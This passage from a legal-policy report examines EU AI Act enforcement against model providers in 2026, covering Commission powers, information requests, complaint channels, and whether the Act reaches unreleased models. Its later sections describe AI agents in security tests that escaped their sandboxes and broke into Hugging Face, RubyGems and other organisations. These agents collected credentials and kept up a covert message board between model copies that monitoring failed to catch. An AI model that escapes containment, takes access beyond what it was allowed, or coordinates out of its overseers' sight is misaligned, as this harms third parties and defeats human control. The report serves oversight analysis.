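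| Daily penalties | No clear power | Yes |

Smaller companies could face much larger fines over a model than over a chatbot. For AI systems, fines on small and medium-sized firms are capped at the lower of the two amounts. The omnibus extends this cap to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Article 101 has no such cap for models. A mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million risks a fine of up to €3 million for an ordinary breach involving its chatbot, but up to €15 million for one involving its model.

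Orrick also notes that if the Office establishes a breach, it can recover the costs of its investigation, including staff costs, from the company.

### How the Council shaped the powers

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have let it define these powers itself, in an implementing act. The Cypriot presidency of the Council instead wrote them into the AI Act, borrowing from the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the 2019 law on product checks, as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026) explained in January. In another part of the omnibus, on testing AI in the real world, the presidency argued that lawmakers could not lawfully delegate essential rules that affect fundamental rights. That argument would apply at least as strongly to the power to search offices.

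In the first Council draft, the Office had to open an investigation whenever it had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), dated 12 February, changed "shall" to "may", and the final law kept the change. The Office, which has few staff, can therefore choose its cases, but a complainant cannot insist that reasonable suspicion obliges it to act. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* presented the draft as a trade in which the Office risked losing some freedom but gained a firmer basis for its investigations, though on this point the Office gained freedom.

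National governments also wanted more say when the Office's decisions affected their markets. In February, the presidency responded by letting the Office hand proceedings to national authorities, for example in cases of particular national sensitivity (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, 2026). A March note of the same name (Council of the EU, 2026) explained why the text now listed exceptions for police, border authorities, courts and financial institutions. It also added time limits, access to the case file and a duty to publish decisions.

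When ambassadors approved the Council's position on 13 March, Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* reported that it "puts the brakes on the Commission's ambitions". The position did restrain the Commission's plans for the AI Office's jurisdiction. The argument for centralising supervision was that the Commission already supervised the models and could apply the rules more coherently if it also supervised the products built on them, while the argument against was that national authorities already knew sectors such as banking and policing.

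Parliament adopted its position on 26 March and wanted a guarantee of adequate staff and money for the Office (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In April, a revised mandate from the Council of the EU (2026) still listed the division of powers between the Office and national authorities as an open issue. The two sides reached a provisional agreement on 7 May (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The final law provides for "adequate resources" for the Office, but without prejudice to the EU's budget procedure, so it does not commit any money.

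Between February and July, officials gained the right to seal premises and records, but the Commission lost most of its freedom to define its powers further, because implementing acts can now cover only matters such as access to the file and time limits. The text also dropped an express ban on demanding material protected by legal or journalistic privilege. The preamble still requires the Office to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but that safeguard is less specific. If a national authority asks the Office to look into a system, the Office must now reply within four months and give reasons if it refuses.

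### A company that sells a model and a chatbot

Suppose a company sells access to a model through an API and also sells a chatbot built on it. If the Commission doubts that the company tested the model's hacking abilities properly, it can request the records under Article 91 and, if they are insufficient, test the model under Article 92. It cannot search the company's offices for this purpose. If it suspects that the chatbot produces nude images of real people without their consent, it can use all the powers in Article 75a. From 2 December 2026, the omnibus bans systems that do this without adequate safeguards. If another company builds a chatbot on the same model and it does the same thing, a national authority normally investigates the chatbot, while the Commission still supervises the model.

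The company could not escape the Office by moving the chatbot to a subsidiary, because Article 75(1) covers companies in the same group.

Evidence about a chatbot will often concern the model inside it. The omnibus's preamble lists data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards against banned images, and developers normally apply both to the model. An inspector investigating the chatbot could therefore have good reason to ask how the company filtered the model's training data. The Office may use what it collects only "for the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act, including Chapter V, so records from a chatbot inspection could apparently support a case about the model. But under the preamble, the Commission can use information from an investigation under either the AI Act or the Digital Services Act to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

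However, the Office could not use the chatbot as a pretext for unrelated demands. It must state the purpose of each request and inspection, and the company can challenge a decision at the Court of Justice. The Office would find it hard to defend a decision about labelling AI-generated images that also demanded the results of tests for biological weapons risks.

For now, the Office can use these powers to enforce only a few rules, because the main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. Until then, chatbot investigations will mostly concern prohibited practices and transparency, such as marking AI-generated content. The duties that matter most for dangerous capabilities, including risk assessment, apply to the model, and when enforcing those the Commission cannot search for records or order a company to preserve them.

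## August and September 2026: the first formal requests for information

The Commission first used its powers over model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, by sending written requests for information. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, access for outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests that week in an interview for the Euractiv article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

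The Commission has published neither the questions nor the names of the companies. Most public information comes from Virkkunen, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier and the lawyer Mätzler. Some press reports get basic facts wrong. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to 1 September, but the Commission sent them a week earlier and confirmed them to reporters on that date. The headline of *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, from a Ukrainian news site, calls the requests "inspections", although they were questionnaires.

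### Two sets of questions

The security questions covered how developers protect their models and the physical infrastructure that runs them. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the main concern was preventing people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

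Virkkunen named the same three subjects in a speech in Dublin on 14 October: "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the speech and reports that she told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In August she had instead talked about thieves getting in. Both accounts describe the first requests, so the questionnaire probably covered both risks.

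Article 55 does not oblige a provider to let outside evaluators test its model. That commitment comes from the Code of Practice. A company that has not signed the code could truthfully answer the question about outside evaluators by saying that it gives them no access, and the lack of access alone would not break the law. The Commission could then ask how else the company meets its duty to test the model by state-of-the-art methods.

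The copyright questions went to a wider group. Virkkunen said that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. The AI Accountability Lab had counted 20 missing summaries on 7 August, which could belong to at most 20 companies. At least ten recipients must therefore have been companies that the lab had not listed or that had not replied to the Commission's informal questions.

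Sources disagree about whether "more than 30" refers to the copyright group or to all recipients. Euractiv applies the figure to the copyright questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, applies it to all the requests. Both can be right if nearly every recipient got copyright questions and a smaller number also got safety questions. Mätzler's account supports this, since he writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their Article 55 duties.

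### Form and deadlines

Mätzler remarks that the "Simple request for information" was not as simple as its title suggests. In his view the requests show that the AI Office expected providers to have used the previous year to:

- check whether their models count as general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk;
- draft the technical documentation;
- appoint an EU representative, if they need one;
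- sign the code, or meet the requirements of its three chapters in another way.

The first item is probably the hardest for a small developer, because a company that had never considered whether the Act covers its model would have had to work out its legal position before answering.

Article 91 requires every request to contain a deadline, but Virkkunen and Regnier did not mention one in their reported remarks. In an article of 2 December, Mätzler draws lessons from handling the requests, so at least some providers had probably replied by then.

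Euractiv reports that companies must answer, and that the Commission can send a second request to a company that does not, then fine it if it ignores that one too. Article 101 would allow a fine without the second request. The Commission may still prefer to warn a company first, especially when the company could argue from the title of the first request that answering was voluntary.

AFP describes the requests as a preliminary step to a possible formal investigation. They do not mean that the Commission suspects every recipient of a breach, but some recipients of the copyright questions had not published a document that the Act requires, and for them the request came close to an accusation.

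### Why some providers got no request

The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers had not received a request because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them in recent months. Regnier similarly explained that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the Office, according to Agence Europe, as cited in Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

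Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. The Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not say whether either had received a request in August. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are more likely recipients, because they had not signed the code and the Commission had told non-signatories to expect more questions. Nobody has confirmed that any of them received a request.

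Skipping these companies saved time for a small office, which had no reason to ask formally for documents it already held. However, it left the Office with the weakest legal hold over statements from the companies it knew best. Article 101 allows fines for misleading answers to Article 91 requests, but a company that misleads the Office in an informal conversation does not obviously risk that fine.

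The other disadvantage is that a provider that had never received a formal request could object to a compliance evaluation, because the Office has to ask for information before it conducts one. The Office could remove this obstacle at any time by sending a request. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office had formally questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary, the Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

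### The pace compared with the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is a useful comparison because the Commission also enforces it directly against the largest companies. Its strictest rules began to apply to the first group of very large platforms and search engines in late August 2023, four months after the Commission designated them. On 12 October the Commission sent its first formal request under the Act to X, about the spread of terrorist content and hate speech after Hamas's attack on Israel.

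| | Digital Services Act, largest platforms | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Duties began | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2025 |
| Commission could enforce them from | 25 August 2023 | 2 August 2026 |
| First formal request | 12 October 2023 | 24 August 2026 |
| Days after enforcement powers began | 48 | 22 |
| Days after duties began | 48 | 387 |
| First recipients | One company | More than 30 companies |
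| Did the Commission name them? | Yes | No |

The AI Office was faster once it had its powers, partly because it had had a year to prepare. It was much slower counting from when providers' duties began, but lawmakers caused that delay by postponing the powers.

The Commission's first request to X was about a particular crisis, and its published deadlines were six days for questions about X's crisis response and 19 days for the rest. Users, researchers and rival companies knew what the Commission was looking for and could send evidence. The first AI Act requests covered several subjects at once, and the Commission kept the recipients secret, so outsiders could not easily help check the answers. The secrecy has some justification for questions about security, since details of a company's defences would help attackers. It is harder to justify for companies that had not published a training-data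 summary, because anyone can see that the summary is missing.

Early requests for information did not bring quick results under the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023, about 115 days after the rules began to apply, and did not fine the company until December 2025. By 25 November 2026, 115 days after enforcement of the AI Act began, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings against a model provider. It also had more than 30 replies to read, whereas in October 2023 it had started with one.

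### What a written answer can establish

A written request works best when the law requires a particular document, because the company either can produce it or cannot. In April 2024, for example, the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to supply the risk assessment that the Digital Services Act required before the company launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, in France and Spain. TikTok missed the deadline. The Commission opened proceedings five days after the request, and TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. In August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently, without the Commission having had to prove that they were addictive.

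The technical documentation, the copyright policy and, for models with systemic risk, the records of evaluations are similar. If a provider of a recent model has none of these, it has broken the law, however safe the model is. A provider could write a document after the request arrives. The Commission can ask when the provider wrote it and request earlier versions, but in a case about a model it cannot search the provider's computers to check.

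Security is much harder to judge from a written answer, because a company can describe its access controls and isolated test environments honestly and still be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems, The Star reports. If the Commission had asked about isolation a few weeks earlier, Anthropic might well have replied in good faith that the tests were isolated. Fines would not have helped, since the Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent breaches.

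| Subject | What a reply can show | What the Commission has to check elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary | Why the company has not published one | Whether the sources it lists are complete |
| Copyright policy | Whether a policy exists and what it covers | Whether the company's web crawlers obey rights holders' refusals |
| Security | Which protections the company believes it has | Whether they would stop a thief or contain a model |
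| Outside evaluators | Who had access, to which versions and for how long | Whether the evaluators agree with that account |
| Monitoring of use | What the company looks for and how many cases it has found | How much misuse it fails to notice |

The answers about evaluators are the easiest to check, because the Office can ask the evaluators. Publishers can check part of the copyright answers against their server logs, which record which crawlers visited and when. A publisher that had refused permission could show that a company's crawler visited anyway. The log would not help if the crawler concealed its identity, or if the company got the pages from an archive such as Common Crawl.

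A request is useful even when the Commission cannot check the answer immediately. It commits the company to one account, and the Commission can fine the company if evidence later shows that the account was misleading. The Commission can also compare recipients' replies. If most developers of advanced models limited which employees can copy the weights and one did not, that company would have to explain why. How useful these accounts are therefore depends on what the Commission can learn from people other than the provider.

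### Three ways to report a provider

The Commission offers three channels for such information, which Mätzler mentions together with the first requests. Only two were new in the summer of 2026. The third, for whistleblowers, opened at the end of November 2025 (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
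| Downstream complaints | Businesses that build AI systems on another company's model | Model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Models, and AI systems that the Office supervises | Yes, if they wish |

The European Commission promises to treat a business's complaint about its model supplier confidentially, but the supplier can still learn who complained. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the company under investigation can read the file when it exercises its rights of defence, and that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the file. A small firm whose product depends on one model would have to be very confident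 of its case, or ready to switch suppliers, before complaining.

The general tool, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, accepts complaints about chatbots and other AI systems under the Office's exclusive supervision. It expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set the obligations of model providers. A novelist who believes that a developer ignored an opt-out when training a model therefore cannot use it, and can use the downstream channel only if they also build AI products. None of the three forms is for rights holders, who have the strongest interest in the copyright answers that the Commission requested in August.

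PPC Land also found that the tool's page leaves out some of the amended Act's exceptions to the Office's jurisdiction, which cover AI systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Someone with a complaint about a bank's own AI system could therefore send it to the wrong authority, though the Office can pass it on to a national authority if the complainant agrees.

Whistleblowers could give the Commission the evidence it most needs, because they can see what a company left out of its reply. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets them attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can all use it, according to Pingen. An engineer could, for example, tell the Office that a security test had failed a month before the company described its defences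 as effective. The Office could then request the records of that test, and the company would have to produce them or risk a fine for refusing or for falsely denying that they exist.

Legal protection for people who use the tool began only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, so anyone who reported a provider in the first eight months lacked it. The protection may also matter less for the staff who know most about the leading models, because many of them work in California and would probably have to rely on American law if their company retaliated.

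## October to December 2026: test incidents and the dispute over unreleased models

In October 2026 the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Until then it had dealt with both companies mostly through informal talks. The companies and the Commission disagree with some readers of the Act, and perhaps with each other, about whether Chapter V covers unreleased models.

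### What happened in the tests

To judge a model's risks, developers test how well it can hack. They run these tests in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no connection to real systems. They may switch off safeguards to measure the model's full ability.

The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. Five days later, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from its own models. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model with the filters against high-risk hacking switched off. The models escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, apparently without human instruction.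 They collected passwords and access keys and spread through several internal systems over a weekend, according to *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026), a guide by the law firm HSF Kramer. OpenAI has said it learned of the breach only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

OpenAI staff gave more detail at a security conference on 5 August. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, reports that copies of the models had been sharing results on a message board they improvised inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI removed the board, and a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. Monitoring should have caught this but did not. OpenAI's full report, published on 26 August, left out that staff had noticed the unusual communication in May and June and let training continue, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026),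 an article by the Chinese legal commentator Zhang Ying that draws on outside experts' investigations.

Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure, and disclosed in late July that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic said the models had been told they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet.

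Two more OpenAI cases became public in September. In one, agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, independent researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software library, in May. RubyGems had suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the site, but said they did so only for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

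On 18 September Google said a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, after guessing login details that it treated as permitted under the test. That week reporters asked the Commission about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. A spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen nevertheless promised that month to convene the leading developers to discuss how to pace the technology.

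### What the companies reported to the AI Office

The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before it gained its powers, according to Foo's Reuters story *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, that the company had not reported the RubyGems incident.

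Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German website incident. Euractiv reports that it did not, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it did. OpenAI may have filed the report between the two statements.

| Case | How it became public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | Yes |
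| Anthropic models, three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it in late July | Not publicly known |
| OpenAI agents, German-language website | Media reports around the start of September | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI agents, RubyGems | Researchers disclosed it on 11 September | None by 18 September |
| Google model, three companies | Google disclosed it on 18 September | Not publicly known |

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may interpret the duty to report serious incidents narrowly. The Act leaves room for this because its definition covers only particular kinds of serious harm. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But nothing was stolen from the German website and no measurable harm was demonstrated, and The Next Web points out that no deadline obviously applies when a model merely behaves in ways that nobody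 intended. RubyGems is a harder case for OpenAI, because a four-day suspension is measurable harm if OpenAI's agents caused it.

In early September the Commission warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. On 16 September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting faster and disclosed further cases. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), at the end of November companies still decided how, when and what to report. The AI Office can notice a missing report only if it learns of the incident some other way, and in the RubyGems case outside researchers took four months to make the incident public.

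### From requests to possible proceedings

Euronews reported on 14 October that the Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen did not name the companies in her Dublin speech that day, as Constantin notes, but the Commission later did.

The panel had discussed the incidents with Virkkunen in October. Its experts warned that leading developers were building more powerful models with inadequate security, that many incidents might go unreported, and that more capable models tended to drift further from their design objectives, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

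On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission could open them in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said that the Office had wanted more detail about the breaches and about whether they affected organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing both companies' replies, which it was still doing on 6 December. Opening proceedings would start the procedure for a fine but would not establish a breach.

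Requests for information are therefore the only one of its main powers over model providers that the Commission has publicly used. It has not announced:

- an evaluation of a model under Article 92;
- a request for measures under Article 93, or a decision making a provider's commitments binding;
- interim measures;
- a fine under Article 101.

The AI Office does not have to publish evaluation results, so it could have begun an evaluation without the public knowing. A company would have little reason to announce that its model was being evaluated.

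Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. This contradicts the claim that Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, made to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Office can only impose fines and cannot restrict models on the European market. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab sees a more practical limit. Pandit told Soares that a company can respond that it has shut down the model and now uses another, which would leave the way it tests models unchanged.

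A case against two American companies would also be politically risky. In July the Commission fined Google $1 billion under another EU technology law, and President Trump responded by threatening "substantial" tariffs, as The Next Web reported in August.

### The argument that testing is outside the Act

Scannell is the most quoted critic of the Commission's position. Bot Mutiny reports that he told Euronews the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks lawmakers never envisaged agents escaping during tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company has put an agent into service because it escaped.

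The Act's text gives this side considerable support. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the market, and a company is a model's provider only if it places that model on the market.

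Under these provisions, the Commission must show both that the exclusion for testing does not apply and that the company owed duties for the model in question. Showing the first is not enough, because the duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply to providers.

Küsters applies this to the Hugging Face breach. He argues that Article 2(8) excludes the test from the AI Act and that the duty to report serious incidents covers only providers of models on the market, so the incident had no clear reporting channel. He considers the gap structural because developers, by definition, run their most demanding tests before release. But he attributes the breach to an unreleased model, whereas Arnold and Llerena describe two models and call only one unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI was its provider and had all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

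Another exclusion, in Article 2(6), covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A company would find it hard to rely on this exclusion if it also planned to sell the model, or if its engineers used the model to write ordinary code.

### Does an escape change the legal position?

An anonymous Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

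This is a sensible policy but a weak reading of "placing on the market". The Act defines the term as supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply its model to Hugging Face and did not know the model was there. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, made a related point to Soares about the EU's product liability rules, under which manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. With AI, Gori said, regulators must decide whether "I didn't want this to happen" is a sufficient answer or whether they should examine what the company did to prevent it.

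The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which helps the Commission somewhat. However, that phrase fits a planned trial outside the laboratory better than an accident. Anthropic's cases are slightly closer to real-world testing than OpenAI's, because the test environment was unintentionally connected to the internet from the start. Even if a court accepted that the incidents were real-world testing, the Commission would still have to show that the companies were providers with duties under the Act.

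### Duties over a model's whole life

The Commission's broader position, as it told Soares, is that the provider of an advanced model must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the main training run. Article 55 supports this position because its duty to assess risks covers a model's development. The Act's preamble also mentions measures throughout a model's life.

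The European Commission's 2025 guidelines require technical documentation and a training-data summary for models "placed on the market", but require systemic-risk assessment "for each model throughout its entire lifecycle", without mentioning the market. At least one duty in Chapter V, the duty to notify the Commission of very large training runs, can begin before release.

Critics can reply that the Act expressly requires this early notification but has no similar rule for incident reports. The guidelines also cannot make a company a provider if it never releases the model. The Commission's argument is therefore strongest when the company later sells the model it tested. The duty to assess risks from development would then cover the tests, and the Commission could ask what precautions the company took before running them. Bloomberg's sources seem to have had a similar argument in mind when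 they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The argument has much less support in the text when a model never reaches customers. According to The Next Web, OpenAI has said that an internal research model it never released was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

### Models that share a lineage with released ones

The guidelines treat versions from one large pre-training run as a single model, and this rule applies to development "whether before or after the model has been placed on the market". It could therefore also cover many unreleased models, although the Commission has not spelled this out in its reported statements about the incidents.

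Suppose a company finishes a pre-training run in January and starts selling a model based on it in March. In May it produces a stronger version from the same run, and in July that version breaks out of a test. Under the guidelines, the two versions are one model, which has been on the market since March. The exclusions for work before release would no longer apply, and the company's risk-assessment and reporting duties would cover both versions. If the company had built the stronger version from a new pre-training run in April, it would be a new model, and the exclusions would apply until its release.

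Zhang observes in Huxiu that developers rarely train advanced models from scratch and usually upgrade existing ones. Zhang treats this as proof that the Act's drafters misunderstood how companies build models. If the observation is right, many of the models that Zhang considers unregulated would fall under the Act according to the guidelines.

OpenAI or Anthropic could object that this makes the research exclusion almost worthless, because selling one version would bring all later experiments on it under supervision. The Commission could answer that the exclusion still protects new pre-training runs, and that companies alter and merge models so freely that any narrower definition of a model would be hard to apply. The Court of Justice might agree with the companies, since the guidelines do not bind it and the Act does not define a model by its training run.

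### Does internal use count as release?

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. "That is not enough for legal certainty," said Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act. He added that lawmakers would need to update the law if the exclusion turned out to be broad.

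*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the fullest analysis of the arguments on both sides. "Placing on the market" could be read to include use in the provider's own business. Pistillo doubts that a court would go that far, because this reading would erase most of the difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service, two terms that the Act keeps apart.

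He finds another argument more persuasive. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, a model should count as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Companies that use a model internally usually connect it to tools, files and permissions so that it can do useful work, which makes it part of a system. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* makes the same argument.

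This reading has three weak points. A recital can help to interpret the Act but cannot create an obligation that is not in the articles. The Act defines putting into service in terms of use "in the Union", so a tool that only engineers in California use may not qualify. Under the same recital, the duties do not apply to a provider's own model in purely internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

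The argument is also stronger for everyday internal use than for tests. Apollo Research reads Article 2(8) as covering the time before any deployment, whether internal or external. On that reading, a company could experiment freely with a new model but would lose the exclusion once its staff began to rely on the model for their work. A long period before release could then fall under supervision. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and METR estimated in 2026 that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones.

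The proviso about people's rights may give the Commission a better argument about the tests themselves. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and HSF Kramer's lawyers think a personal data breach remains reportable under data protection law even if no human carried it out. If the models exposed the data of people in the EU, the Commission could argue that OpenAI's use of the models affected those people's rights and was no longer purely internal. OpenAI could respond that the proviso covers processes a company chooses to run, such as screening job applicants, and not the results of an accident.

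The Code of Practice adds little to the law on this point, but OpenAI and Anthropic both promised under it to describe in their model reports how they use a model, including to develop other models, and to explain how the versions they sell or use differ in risk. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Because the code is voluntary and ties the reports to market release, it cannot extend the Act to models that a company never sells. Pandit suggests that the Office check whether the two companies kept their other promises under the code, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents and adding safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. The Office could do this for models already on sale without first settling what the Act requires for unreleased ones.

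### Facts that would decide a case

| Fact | Helps the Commission | Helps the company |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the model | Same pre-training run as a model on the EU market | A new run |
| Plans for the model | The company later released it | The company kept it for research |
| Use at the time | Staff, including some in the EU, already relied on it | Only testers used it |
| Harm | The breach affected organisations or people in the EU | It had no effect in the EU |
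| Timing | The failure continued after 2 August 2026 | It ended before that date |

The company knows most of these facts and the Commission does not, so there is good reason to begin with requests for information. A company could refuse to answer by arguing that it had no duties for the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied, so no court has yet had to decide whether that argument is valid.

The Hugging Face case looks stronger for the Commission than the others. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident, but warn that it may not require companies to report future ones. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, would explain the difference, since a company could run its next test with only unreleased models. OpenAI can still argue that the other, unreleased model did most of the damage.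 The Office would need the test logs to determine what each model did.

The Hugging Face and RubyGems breaches took place before 2 August, at a time when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct that ended before the penalty existed. This objection would not apply to a failure that continued into August, such as an unreported incident or an outdated risk assessment.

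The dispute also affects the Commission's power under Article 92 to evaluate general-purpose AI models. If an unreleased model does not meet that definition, the Commission cannot demand access to it. It might then have to test a released version and infer how the unreleased one behaved.

Küsters wants the Commission to set out, through the code, guidance or a separate mechanism, how companies should report incidents from pre-release tests. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

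### Internal use under three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models. These laws depend less than the AI Act does on whether a model has been released, but they set a much higher threshold for harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models, as Pistillo notes. According to Huxiu, companies must report on these assessments to the state every quarter. Illinois's SB 315 expressly covers the development of models as well as their deployment, and will require annual outside audits from 2028. In both states, the main duty to publish information about a model still begins when the company deploys it.

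New York's RAISE Act, like the Illinois law, takes effect at the start of 2027. All three laws require companies to report "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena found that the laws define the term identically. The definition does not require the company to have released the model, so a breakout during a test could qualify in all three states.

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach meets all the conditions of the fourth kind. The models may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and it is hard to show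 that a breach with limited costs and no injuries made a catastrophe more likely.

| | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company have released the model? | Disputed | No, for incident reports |
| Harm needed for a reportable incident | Serious harm to health, property, infrastructure, rights or the environment | Injury, mass casualties or very large damage, except for some cases of deception |
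| Would the Hugging Face breach qualify? | Probably, if GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market | Doubtful |

When a report is due, the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers so they can request more detail. They also criticise some of the laws for restricting what a state may share with others from companies' assessments of internal use.

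## Since September 2026: could the EU's powers help check an international agreement?

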